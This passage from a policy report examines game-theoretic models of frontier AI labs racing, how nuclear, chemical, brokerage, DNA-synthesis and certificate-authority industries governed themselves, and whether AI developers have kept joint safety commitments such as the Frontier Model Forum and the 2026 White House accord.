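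Weakest-link problems can be comparatively easy to solve. Once every other country has eliminated smallpox, the last one has a strong reason to eliminate it too, because its own citizens benefit. In the AI game, however, the last lab still earns 5 by going fast while the others are careful. So a pacing agreement can be both a weakest-link problem, which one lab can ruin, and a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab gains by defecting. Best-shot work, where one success is enough for everyone, doesn't need universal membership, so a consortium could start there while questions of pace remain unsettled.

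### From one race to many rounds

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. Teams race once to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is "enmity". When e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

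When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ measures how much skill matters. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing, where e measures the enmity between teams. But the team already had a one-in-n chance of winning among n teams, so the cut also adds ε/n to its risk of causing a disaster. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both at 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Less enmity, fewer teams and a greater role for skill all make this race safer.

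Surprisingly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own and 42% if every team knows both. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. In the repeated game, information helps sustain the agreement because teams can use it to punish violations. Armstrong and colleagues' teams race only once, so they can use what they learn to compete but not to punish. Members of a pacing agreement would probably do better to share evidence of whether each is keeping its promises than a ranking of who is ahead.

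Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms respond to each other continuously. Safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Three outcomes are possible:

- If the risk is low, pacing cannot last, because either firm does better by racing.
- If the risk is intermediate, both pacing and racing can sustain themselves.
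- If the risk is high, pacing can sustain itself but permanent racing cannot, because a firm gains by slowing down even when its rival does not.

In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profit twice as fast as a rival's progress lowers it, and safety research moves at half the top speed of development. The boundaries between the three cases are then at effective disaster rates of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time.

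An industry agreement could do most in the intermediate case. Each firm races if it expects the other to race and holds back if it expects the other to hold back, so a credible public commitment might move both to the better outcome. But the firms respond only to dangers that threaten their own profits. A model that put many strangers at risk but left its developer's business intact would count as low risk here. The firms would also have to know roughly how dangerous their models are, which they often don't.

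Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that every lab's research adds to the danger. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff extends the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. If the rule can delay the more capable AI by at most 12 months, the chance is 47%.

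These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The comparisons are more informative. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry benefits much less than it would from a common rule. Under some prize structures, rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

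An agreement on safety spending alone would also achieve less than it seems to. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power cuts the risk from 75% to 53.6%. The risk would fall further if the labs didn't respond by moving more computing power into capability research. Gan concludes that the September 2026 White House accord would not slow the race, since it sets no limit on speed.

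Sharing research is a more ambitious form of cooperation, and models of it reach different conclusions. In Gan's model, labs slow to the coordinated pace if they instantly publish every capability finding, because nobody can get ahead. This result depends on complete and immediate publication, so it offers little support for a partnership that pools some research and keeps the rest private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) warns that cooperation which speeds up development increases the expected damage unless the partners pay a fee to cover it. The paper also accounts for the work of arranging a deal, which includes finding a partner, dividing intellectual property, drafting a contract without revealing secrets and building a way to check compliance.

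### Conditions for an agreement that lasts

**Few members.** In the repeated game, an agreement is harder to sustain when the same total profit is divided among more labs. The total is still 6 when all are careful and 2 when all race, and a lone cheat still takes 5. If the labs always catch cheating, the discount factor they need rises from 0.50 with two labs to 0.69 with three, 0.78 with four and 0.83 with five. At 0.72, three labs can sustain an agreement but four cannot. Yet leaving labs out creates the outsiders who cause leakage. Industry restraint is therefore most likely to work when the frontier has only a few developers and all of them are in the agreement. Each new competitor near the frontier makes restraint harder, whether or not it joins.

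**Observable conduct.** Members have to detect cheating while they can still respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate case, pacing fails if a firm can hide its progress for too long before deployment, because the firm will have a lasting lead by the time its rival notices. They suggest that outside evaluators working within the labs could shorten this delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a numerical example in which a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to deter it. But a country that cheats anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, which is a serious risk if one success could be catastrophic.

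The tools for checking compliance are also least reliable against a developer that cheats. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on the use of AI models after training. Fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them, but the paper found that this readiness depends on the cooperation of the company running the model, which a lab that has decided to break an agreement is no longer giving.

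Competing labs have more reason to restrain themselves when one firm's accident would hurt them all. In a repeated game between two labs, with a discount factor of 0.72 and a 25% chance of detection, staying careful throughout is worth 10.71 to a lab, while cheating until caught is worth 12.27. If every round in which at least one lab is fast also carries a 10% chance of an accident that ends both businesses, the most a lab can expect from cheating falls to 10.67, slightly less than it gets from staying careful. Nuclear operators had a similar incentive, because an accident at one plant threatened them all. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, by contrast, an accident wipes out only the earnings of the company that took the risk, so its rivals have less reason to police it.

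This incentive also disappears if a fast outsider already creates the same 10% risk in every round, because the members' care then does not reduce the risk. The risk only shortens the future they can expect, and they would have to catch 54% of cheating per round to keep the agreement, even before counting any customers they lose to the outsider.

**Excluding the cheat.** A lab's threat to race for ever after one breach is not very believable, because its own payoff would also fall from 3 to 1 and both labs would be tempted to make peace. A penalty that falls only on the cheat is easier to carry out. A one-off penalty of about 4, on top of the return to racing, would make cheating unprofitable without the shared accident risk, again at 0.72 and 25% detection. That is more than a lab earns in a careful round. Losing a committee seat would hurt a lab far less than that, but losing its insurance,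 largest customers or chip supply might be enough. Other companies control most of these, and competition law may limit how far rivals can go in arranging such a penalty together.

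## What happened when other hazardous industries governed themselves?

Older industries have tried several of the penalties that a pacing agreement would need, such as higher insurance premiums, expulsion and the loss of something that every member depends on. American nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and stockbrokers each answer to a body that their own industry funds. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers under the rules of a voluntary consortium. Web browser makers decide which firms may vouch for the identity of websites. In all five industries, one careless firm can hurt many people who had no say in how it was run, although selling shares isn't hazardous in the way that running a reactor is.

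| Body | Who must join | What it checks | What a breach costs | Public authority behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Nobody by law, every US reactor operator in practice | How each plant runs, through long visits by peers | A bad grade, higher premiums, pressure on the chief executive | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant |
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | Members of the trade association | Management practices, with compulsory outside audits since 2005 | Expulsion in principle | Environmental and workplace regulators, which do not enforce the codes |
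| FINRA (stockbrokers) | Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public | Sales practices, finances, brokers' qualifications | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves rules and hears appeals |
| International Gene Synthesis Consortium | Nobody | DNA orders and the customers who place them | Loss of membership | None that enforces the consortium's protocol |
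| Browser makers' lists of trusted certificate authorities | Any authority that wants browsers to accept its certificates | Audits and public logs of certificates | Removal from the list, which usually ends the business | None |

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but every US nuclear utility had reason to fear that a second accident anywhere would end the industry. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) says that nuclear safety was then transformed, and calls this a surprising success for self-regulation.

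INPO's main tool is the inspection. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when the oil industry was looking for a model, the Oil & Gas Journal reported that INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every 24 months, taking five or six weeks each time. The teams include staff on loan from other utilities, who know where to look because they run similar plants. After each inspection, INPO gives the plant a numerical grade.

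The few people who see the grade include those who can act on it. James Ellis, who ran INPO from 2005 to 2012, ranked the engagement of chief executives first among the reasons for its success. Chief executives sit on INPO's board, attend the briefing after an inspection and meet their peers at a conference. If a company is slow to fix a problem, INPO takes the matter to the company's board. Michael Wallace, a former nuclear executive, noted that this pressure can lead to managers losing their jobs and even to a shutdown. INPO had less authority at first. Some members challenged it during its first five years, and it came out stronger after a review by senior executives.

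Only the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can order a plant to close. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) mentions two occasions when the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own body, gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. The following January INPO's president sent the utility's board a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism evidently had more effect once the regulator had made the plant's problems expensive.

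### Why each utility pays for the others' mistakes

INPO's grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance, as both Ellis and Wallace point out. Nearly all the property cover comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the utilities it insures. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), the rating agency AM Best thinks that NEIL underwrites essentially the whole American market. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, set a premium of $4,785,000 for the year and allowed NEIL to call for a further $47,850,000, ten times that amount, if claims exhausted its funds. The plant's owners could therefore have to help pay for an accident at another utility's plant, even if their own was well run.

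The Price-Anderson Act spreads the cost of harm to the public in much the same way. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is otherwise scathing about nuclear regulation, calls this a "suicide pact". He also claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The NRC requires operators to carry property insurance, so a utility that lost it would also be violating a federal requirement.

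Insurance can also make people careless because somebody else pays for the damage, which economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), which applies the question to frontier AI, lists the usual remedies: monitoring customers, pricing each one's risk separately, and refusing cover to those who ignore good practice. An ordinary insurer would struggle to judge how well a nuclear plant's control room runs. INPO does that job, and the mutual's owners want the grades to be honest because they share the losses.

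INPO also has more members than one would expect from the repeated game between labs. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* put the number at 27. This is partly because utilities barely compete. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition between them. A utility that stopped a reactor for repairs therefore had little reason to worry about losing customers to a faster rival, whereas an AI developer that delays a model has good reason to.

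### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Most people who have studied INPO think it made nuclear power safer. Wolak and Taylor, who compared risk regulation in nuclear power and finance, credit INPO's monitoring and incentives with part of the nuclear sector's relative success. This is hard to prove because all the utilities joined at about the same time, leaving no outsiders to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators would have learned from experience anyway.

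*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, gives a less flattering account of the relationship between INPO and the NRC. It argues that the NRC had given way to the companies it was supposed to regulate. The title comes from an NRC official, who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. This was an advocacy report, but it raises a reasonable concern that a public inspector may relax if a private one seems to be doing well. INPO and the NRC still work closely together, and INPO wrote a section of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026.

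Industry and government inspectors can also miss the same problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Inspections by INPO, the industry's own safety body, and the NRC, the federal regulator, had missed it. A second inspector adds little if both rely on the same assurances from the operator.

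Ellis counted confidentiality among INPO's strengths, presumably because managers are franker when their words won't be made public. But it also prevents people who live near a plant from seeing its grade. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO's reports from a public-interest group that had requested them. INPO is therefore accountable to its members and, less directly, to the NRC, but hardly at all to people living near the plants.

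### The chemical industry's velvet glove

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, also followed a disaster. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. King and Lenox cite surveys in which favourable opinion of the American industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the programme in 1989 and made it compulsory for members.

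Members signed up to ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but let them decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association an annual report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, though one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox wrote.

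King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's self-regulation program worked without penalties. They followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories report their emissions of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. The companies that joined the program were dirtier than average to begin with, and in the main comparison they then improved more slowly than non-members.

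That second result is shaky. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, although that test had little data to draw on because few companies joined or left during the period. They found no sign in any version of the analysis that members improved faster. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but companies outside the programme sped up their reductions after 1990 while members kept to roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that had stayed out.

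Comparisons between members and non-members are hard to interpret because companies choose whether to join. If the firms that join are the ones that expect trouble in cutting pollution, members will look worse than non-members whatever the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with instrumental variables, factors that influence whether a company joins but do not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Suppose Dow Chemical comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining now costs the company less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If it joins, its Louisiana plant also enters the programme, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, so that plant's later emissions are a fairer test of the programme.

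Across the study's sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, membership in the programme *raised* a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside it. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel between three and four years of that decline. I would not rely on the exact figure.

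In the earlier draft, which used fewer plants and a different measure, the two economists found no significant average effect. The plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Neither version shows evidence of a worthwhile improvement.

### Why accidents fell when emissions did not

The same pair reached almost the opposite result on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, again between 1988 and 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 elsewhere, but the two groups differed in size and other ways. After adjusting for such differences and for companies' choice to join, the researchers estimated that membership prevented 2.99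 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction.

There are reasons to doubt a figure that large. The estimate rests on 304 accidents and is significant only at the 10% level, according to the slides for a talk on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* Two other estimates in the slides cannot both be right. Without the programme, members would supposedly have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year, but 6.70 of the kind that the codes address, which is a subset of that total. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate. The estimate for fatal accidents alone was not statistically significant. Membership probably did prevent some accidents, but the number is very uncertain.

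Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast with emissions to what a company gains from each improvement. Fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs. Much of the improvement comes from managers being more attentive, which costs little, and workers have their own reasons to want a safe plant. Cutting toxic emissions often requires new equipment, and some of the chemicals were unregulated, so companies could keep releasing them at no cost. The codes seem to have worked where companies already had something to gain. A similar code for AI developers might therefore do more to prevent the theft of model weights, which hurts the developer, than to delay a profitable release that endangers other people.

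The association later introduced outside audits, which became compulsory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants over the same period and found no discernible effect on emissions. These results don't prove that the audits achieved nothing, but they give little reason to expect audits alone to repair a weak scheme, since an audit can change a company's behaviour only if someone acts on a bad result.

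The association gives a more favourable account in *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026), announcing that its members were three times safer than the chemical industry overall, measured by recordable injuries and illnesses. The comparison doesn't separate the programme's effect from that of the kind of company that joins, which is the problem the economists spent most of their effort on.

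Responsible Care did achieve one thing its members wanted. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. This helps shareholders but may be bad for everyone else. Nuclear utilities police one another because each suffers from the others' accidents. A programme that protects companies' reputations without much improving their conduct removes some of that incentive.

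### Brokers who cannot leave

A company that dislikes Responsible Care can leave the association and go on making chemicals. Stockbrokers don't have that option, because American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and the only one is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit with more than 3,000 member firms. It took its present form in 2007, but its predecessor dates back to a 1938 law.

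FINRA writes rules for brokers, examines them before they can work, inspects their firms and punishes breaches. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, including a $57 million fine, for failures that included system outages and giving customers misleading information. It can also expel a firm, which ends the firm's business with the public. Few trade associations could threaten such penalties, because their members would resign.

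The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA must submit its rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. FINRA's constitution requires its board to have more members from outside the industry than industry representatives.

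In 2022, a panel at FINRA, a private regulator, ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah. Alpine appealed. FINRA then accused the firm of violating an order that applied during the appeal and began a faster procedure that could have expelled Alpine before the SEC reviewed the case. Alpine sued, arguing that the Constitution does not let a private company wield this much government power.

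In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in part. It held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a brokerage may not survive being closed for months. But the court let the rest of the proceeding continue, and it did not settle Alpine's argument that FINRA's hearing officers needed a constitutional appointment. The ruling was preliminary, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025. An AI body modelled on FINRA would probably have to give a government agency the chance to review its harshest penalty, expulsion, before the penalty took effect.

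FINRA's results are mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found work elsewhere in the industry within a year. Compulsory membership also did not stop Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme from his brokerage during its decades as a member of FINRA and its predecessor. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite repeated tips.

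### DNA makers and the customer who shops around

Laboratories routinely order DNA over the internet. A few possible orders are dangerous because a skilled person could assemble a virus from the pieces. In 2009 five manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol. Members compare the sequence in each gene order with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse orders they cannot clear. Membership is voluntary, and the consortium has long estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

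Coverage of 80% still leaves the weakest-link problem, because the attacker chooses the supplier. Suppose that 20 suppliers in 100 do no screening. Somebody who tries suppliers at random will need about five attempts to reach one of the 20, and somebody who first reads the consortium's public list of members will need only one. Suppliers outside the consortium also avoid the cost of screening and can deliver sooner, which puts members at a slight competitive disadvantage.

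The screening is also imperfect. In a test published in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. The software's makers had patched it by the time the work was published, and the patched version caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A government would probably have needed longer to change a regulation, so the episode counts in favour of private bodies where speed matters.

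For most of its existence, the consortium has had only government guidance to support it. A 2024 federal framework went further by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. This would have given suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but a May 2025 presidential order called for the framework to be revised or replaced before the requirement had become established.

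### Web browsers and the certificates they refuse

When somebody visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a digital file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep a list of the authorities that their software trusts. If they remove an authority from their lists, visitors to its customers' websites see a security warning, and the customers switch to another authority.

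Browser makers have used this power against firms large and small. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. The browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt within weeks. In 2017 Google decided to phase out trust in certificates from Symantec, one of the world's largest authorities, after a series of failures. Symantec then sold the business to a competitor. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, another long-established firm, which also sold its certificate business.

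Mistakes are unusually easy to detect in this industry. Certificate authorities undergo regular audits, and browser makers also expect them to record their certificates in public logs that anyone can search. The evidence therefore does not depend on the suspected company's honesty. There is no comparable public record of what AI developers do inside their own data centres.

Browser makers and certificate authorities write common rules in a joint forum. In 2019 the forum voted on a shorter maximum lifetime for certificates, which limits the damage from a bad one. Every browser maker that voted supported the change, but it failed because too many authorities opposed it. A few months later Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days, and the authorities had to comply. When Apple proposed much shorter lifetimes in 2025, no authority voted against the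 proposal, presumably because they had learned that Apple could act without them.

This arrangement has the most decisive penalty of the five, and no public authority backs it. The users it protects do not elect anyone at Google or Apple, and a certificate authority that thinks it has been wronged has no regulator to appeal to. Google also runs a certificate authority, so it helps to judge its competitors. The European Union pushed back in 2024 with a law that requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from authorities that European governments approve. Many security researchers opposed the law because a browser maker cannot easily punish a certificate authority it must accept.

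### Features that went with success

After comparing Responsible Care with INPO, King and Lenox hypothesised that self-regulation may need explicit penalties administered by "informed outsiders". Such outsiders have no reason to spare a friend or ruin a rival, but they must know enough to recognise bad conduct. King and Lenox had in mind a state regulator, an independent certifier or perhaps the press. They did not consider browser makers, who fit the description well, except that Google has an interest in its own certificate authority.

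The more effective bodies are also harder to leave. A reactor operator needs insurance, a broker needs FINRA membership and a certificate authority needs browsers to trust its certificates, whereas chemical companies and DNA suppliers can operate without belonging to their associations. Government created the need for membership in FINRA and reinforced it in nuclear power, but the market made certificate authorities depend on browsers. Government backing therefore seems to be one way, but not the only way, to give a private body some power.

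The cost of a penalty to the body that imposes it also matters. Google loses almost nothing when Chrome stops trusting a certificate authority, because website owners buy their certificates elsewhere. A chip maker or cloud company that cut off a large AI developer would lose one of its best customers. Control over something essential is less useful for governing when the controller makes its money by selling that thing to the companies it would have to punish.

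All the stronger cases include outside checks, but the studies of Responsible Care after 2005 suggest that these aren't enough. The quality of the evidence of compliance also varies. INPO's teams spend weeks inside a plant and browser makers can search public logs, whereas chemical companies in the 1990s assessed their own compliance.

### How far five cases can go

These five cases are famous and are not a random sample. Industries that tried to govern themselves and gave up left fewer records to study. The measures of success also differ: accidents and emissions for chemicals, expert opinion for nuclear power, and the fate of individual firms for browsers. Only Responsible Care has good statistical studies, because enough chemical companies stayed out to provide a comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in other concentrated industries nearly every firm adopts such a programme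 at the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify. An AI body that all the leading developers joined at once would have the same problem.

Even with perfect measurement, five cases are too few to show which features make self-governance work. Four features that might matter are high barriers to leaving, outside penalties, good evidence, and the risk that one member's accident will harm the rest. Each can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five. INPO has all four features, so its record cannot show which ones explain its results. The utilities may also have given INPO real authority because they were already determined to improve, in which case copying its rules would not reproduce those results.

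The oil industry had a chance to create a body like INPO after the Deepwater Horizon spill. INPO officials addressed the presidential commission on the spill, and its co-chairman, William Reilly, told Claims Journal (2010) that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation. The Oil & Gas Journal listed several obstacles: the industry is more fragmented than nuclear power, its operations move around, its technologies vary more, companies worry about exposing trade secrets, and collective action by executives raises antitrust concerns. All but the first apply to frontier AI at least as strongly. The commission also advised the industry to keep its safety body separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the main lobbying group, but the Center for Offshore Safety opened in 2011 as part of that institute.

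The timing of these efforts may be the hardest thing to copy, because four of the five followed a catastrophe in their own industry. INPO followed Three Mile Island, Responsible Care followed Bhopal, and FINRA's predecessor came out of the reforms after the crash of 1929. Certificate authorities and browser makers adopted their first common baseline rules a few months after the DigiNotar break-in. The DNA manufacturers organised before any such catastrophe, and their consortium has the least control over its members and the largest gap in coverage outside its membership.

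## Have AI developers kept the promises they made together?

Like the DNA manufacturers, the leading AI developers organised before a catastrophe forced them to. On 21 July 2023 seven American companies made voluntary safety promises at the White House, including one to create or join a body to develop shared standards. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Developers have since backed joint texts in Seoul, Washington, Paris and London, so there is now some record of whether they keep their joint promises.

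### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum is a non-profit consortium supported by its member companies. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and the Forum still had six members in June 2026, when its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), testified to a congressional subcommittee. xAI, Nvidia and the Chinese developers are not members.

The Frontier Model Forum's three stated mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, advance research, and help companies and governments share information. It has published briefs on subjects such as where to set danger thresholds and how to report biological safety tests. In October 2023, its founders and several philanthropists started the AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research. The fund began with just over $10 million, much less than it costs to train one leading model.

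Its most concrete achievement is an agreement on sharing information, which all the members signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out what it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to act on its own.

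Members' experts and lawyers spent about a year settling the agreement's scope. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary, so a member that finds a dangerous flaw may warn the others but seems to have no duty to. Members also seem to have no duty to warn governments. The Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) envisages companies briefing officials informally, on terms that both sides find useful.

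The members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols through this channel, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, although this is the Forum's own account. The best-known case came in April 2026, when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three rivals were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copy American models through distillation. US officials have estimated that this copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an anonymous person familiar with the findings. Cooperation came easily where every member stood to gain from it, as it did among the chemical companies, which cut accidents but not emissions.

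The Forum's mandates don't give it the power to inspect a member, delay a release or punish a breach. An expelled company would lose some useful warnings but keep its chips, customers and insurance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their separate standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Washington in 2023, Seoul in 2024

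The promises AI companies made at the White House in 2023 had eight parts. The companies said they would test models before release, partly with outside experts, and share information about risks. They would protect unreleased weights from theft, let outsiders report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, and publish what their models could and could not do. They also promised to research social risks and use AI on problems such as disease. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

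Many of these promises are hard to break because they don't specify how much a company must do. A company that promises to "invest in cybersecurity" has kept its word if it spends any amount. Several of the promises also applied only to models more powerful than the best of mid-2023, so these did not require companies to change the products they were already selling.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were more specific. Sixteen companies made them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds.

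That last clause commits each company to restraint, even when its rivals are catching up. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them. The signatories created no panel to hear disputes, so they are more like the five strangers at the car crash than the consortium with a charter.

### One accord with two names

The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" are two names the press uses for the same document, the White House agreement of 29 September 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that Trump posted the text online under the first name and that its title is the second. Accounts that use either name also give the same signatories and the same four "layers" of control.

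Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the layers of oversight. A company must monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into computer systems. An internal team must check whether this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator must check independently. A committee of independent board members must receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

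Each company designs its own controls, and the auditor assesses whether they are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with controls designed to do little. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out shared standards, which might eventually give auditors something firmer to test against. For now, the text makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely".

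Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal duty. The strongest description its supporters have offered is "morally binding". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

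CNA carries the White House's list of the dates that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December:

| Date | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (the companies "will aim" to do this) |

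LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one, so "agreed" seems a better word. The first real evidence about the accord will be whether the companies name their auditors and let them publish any findings.

### Paris and Dumfries House

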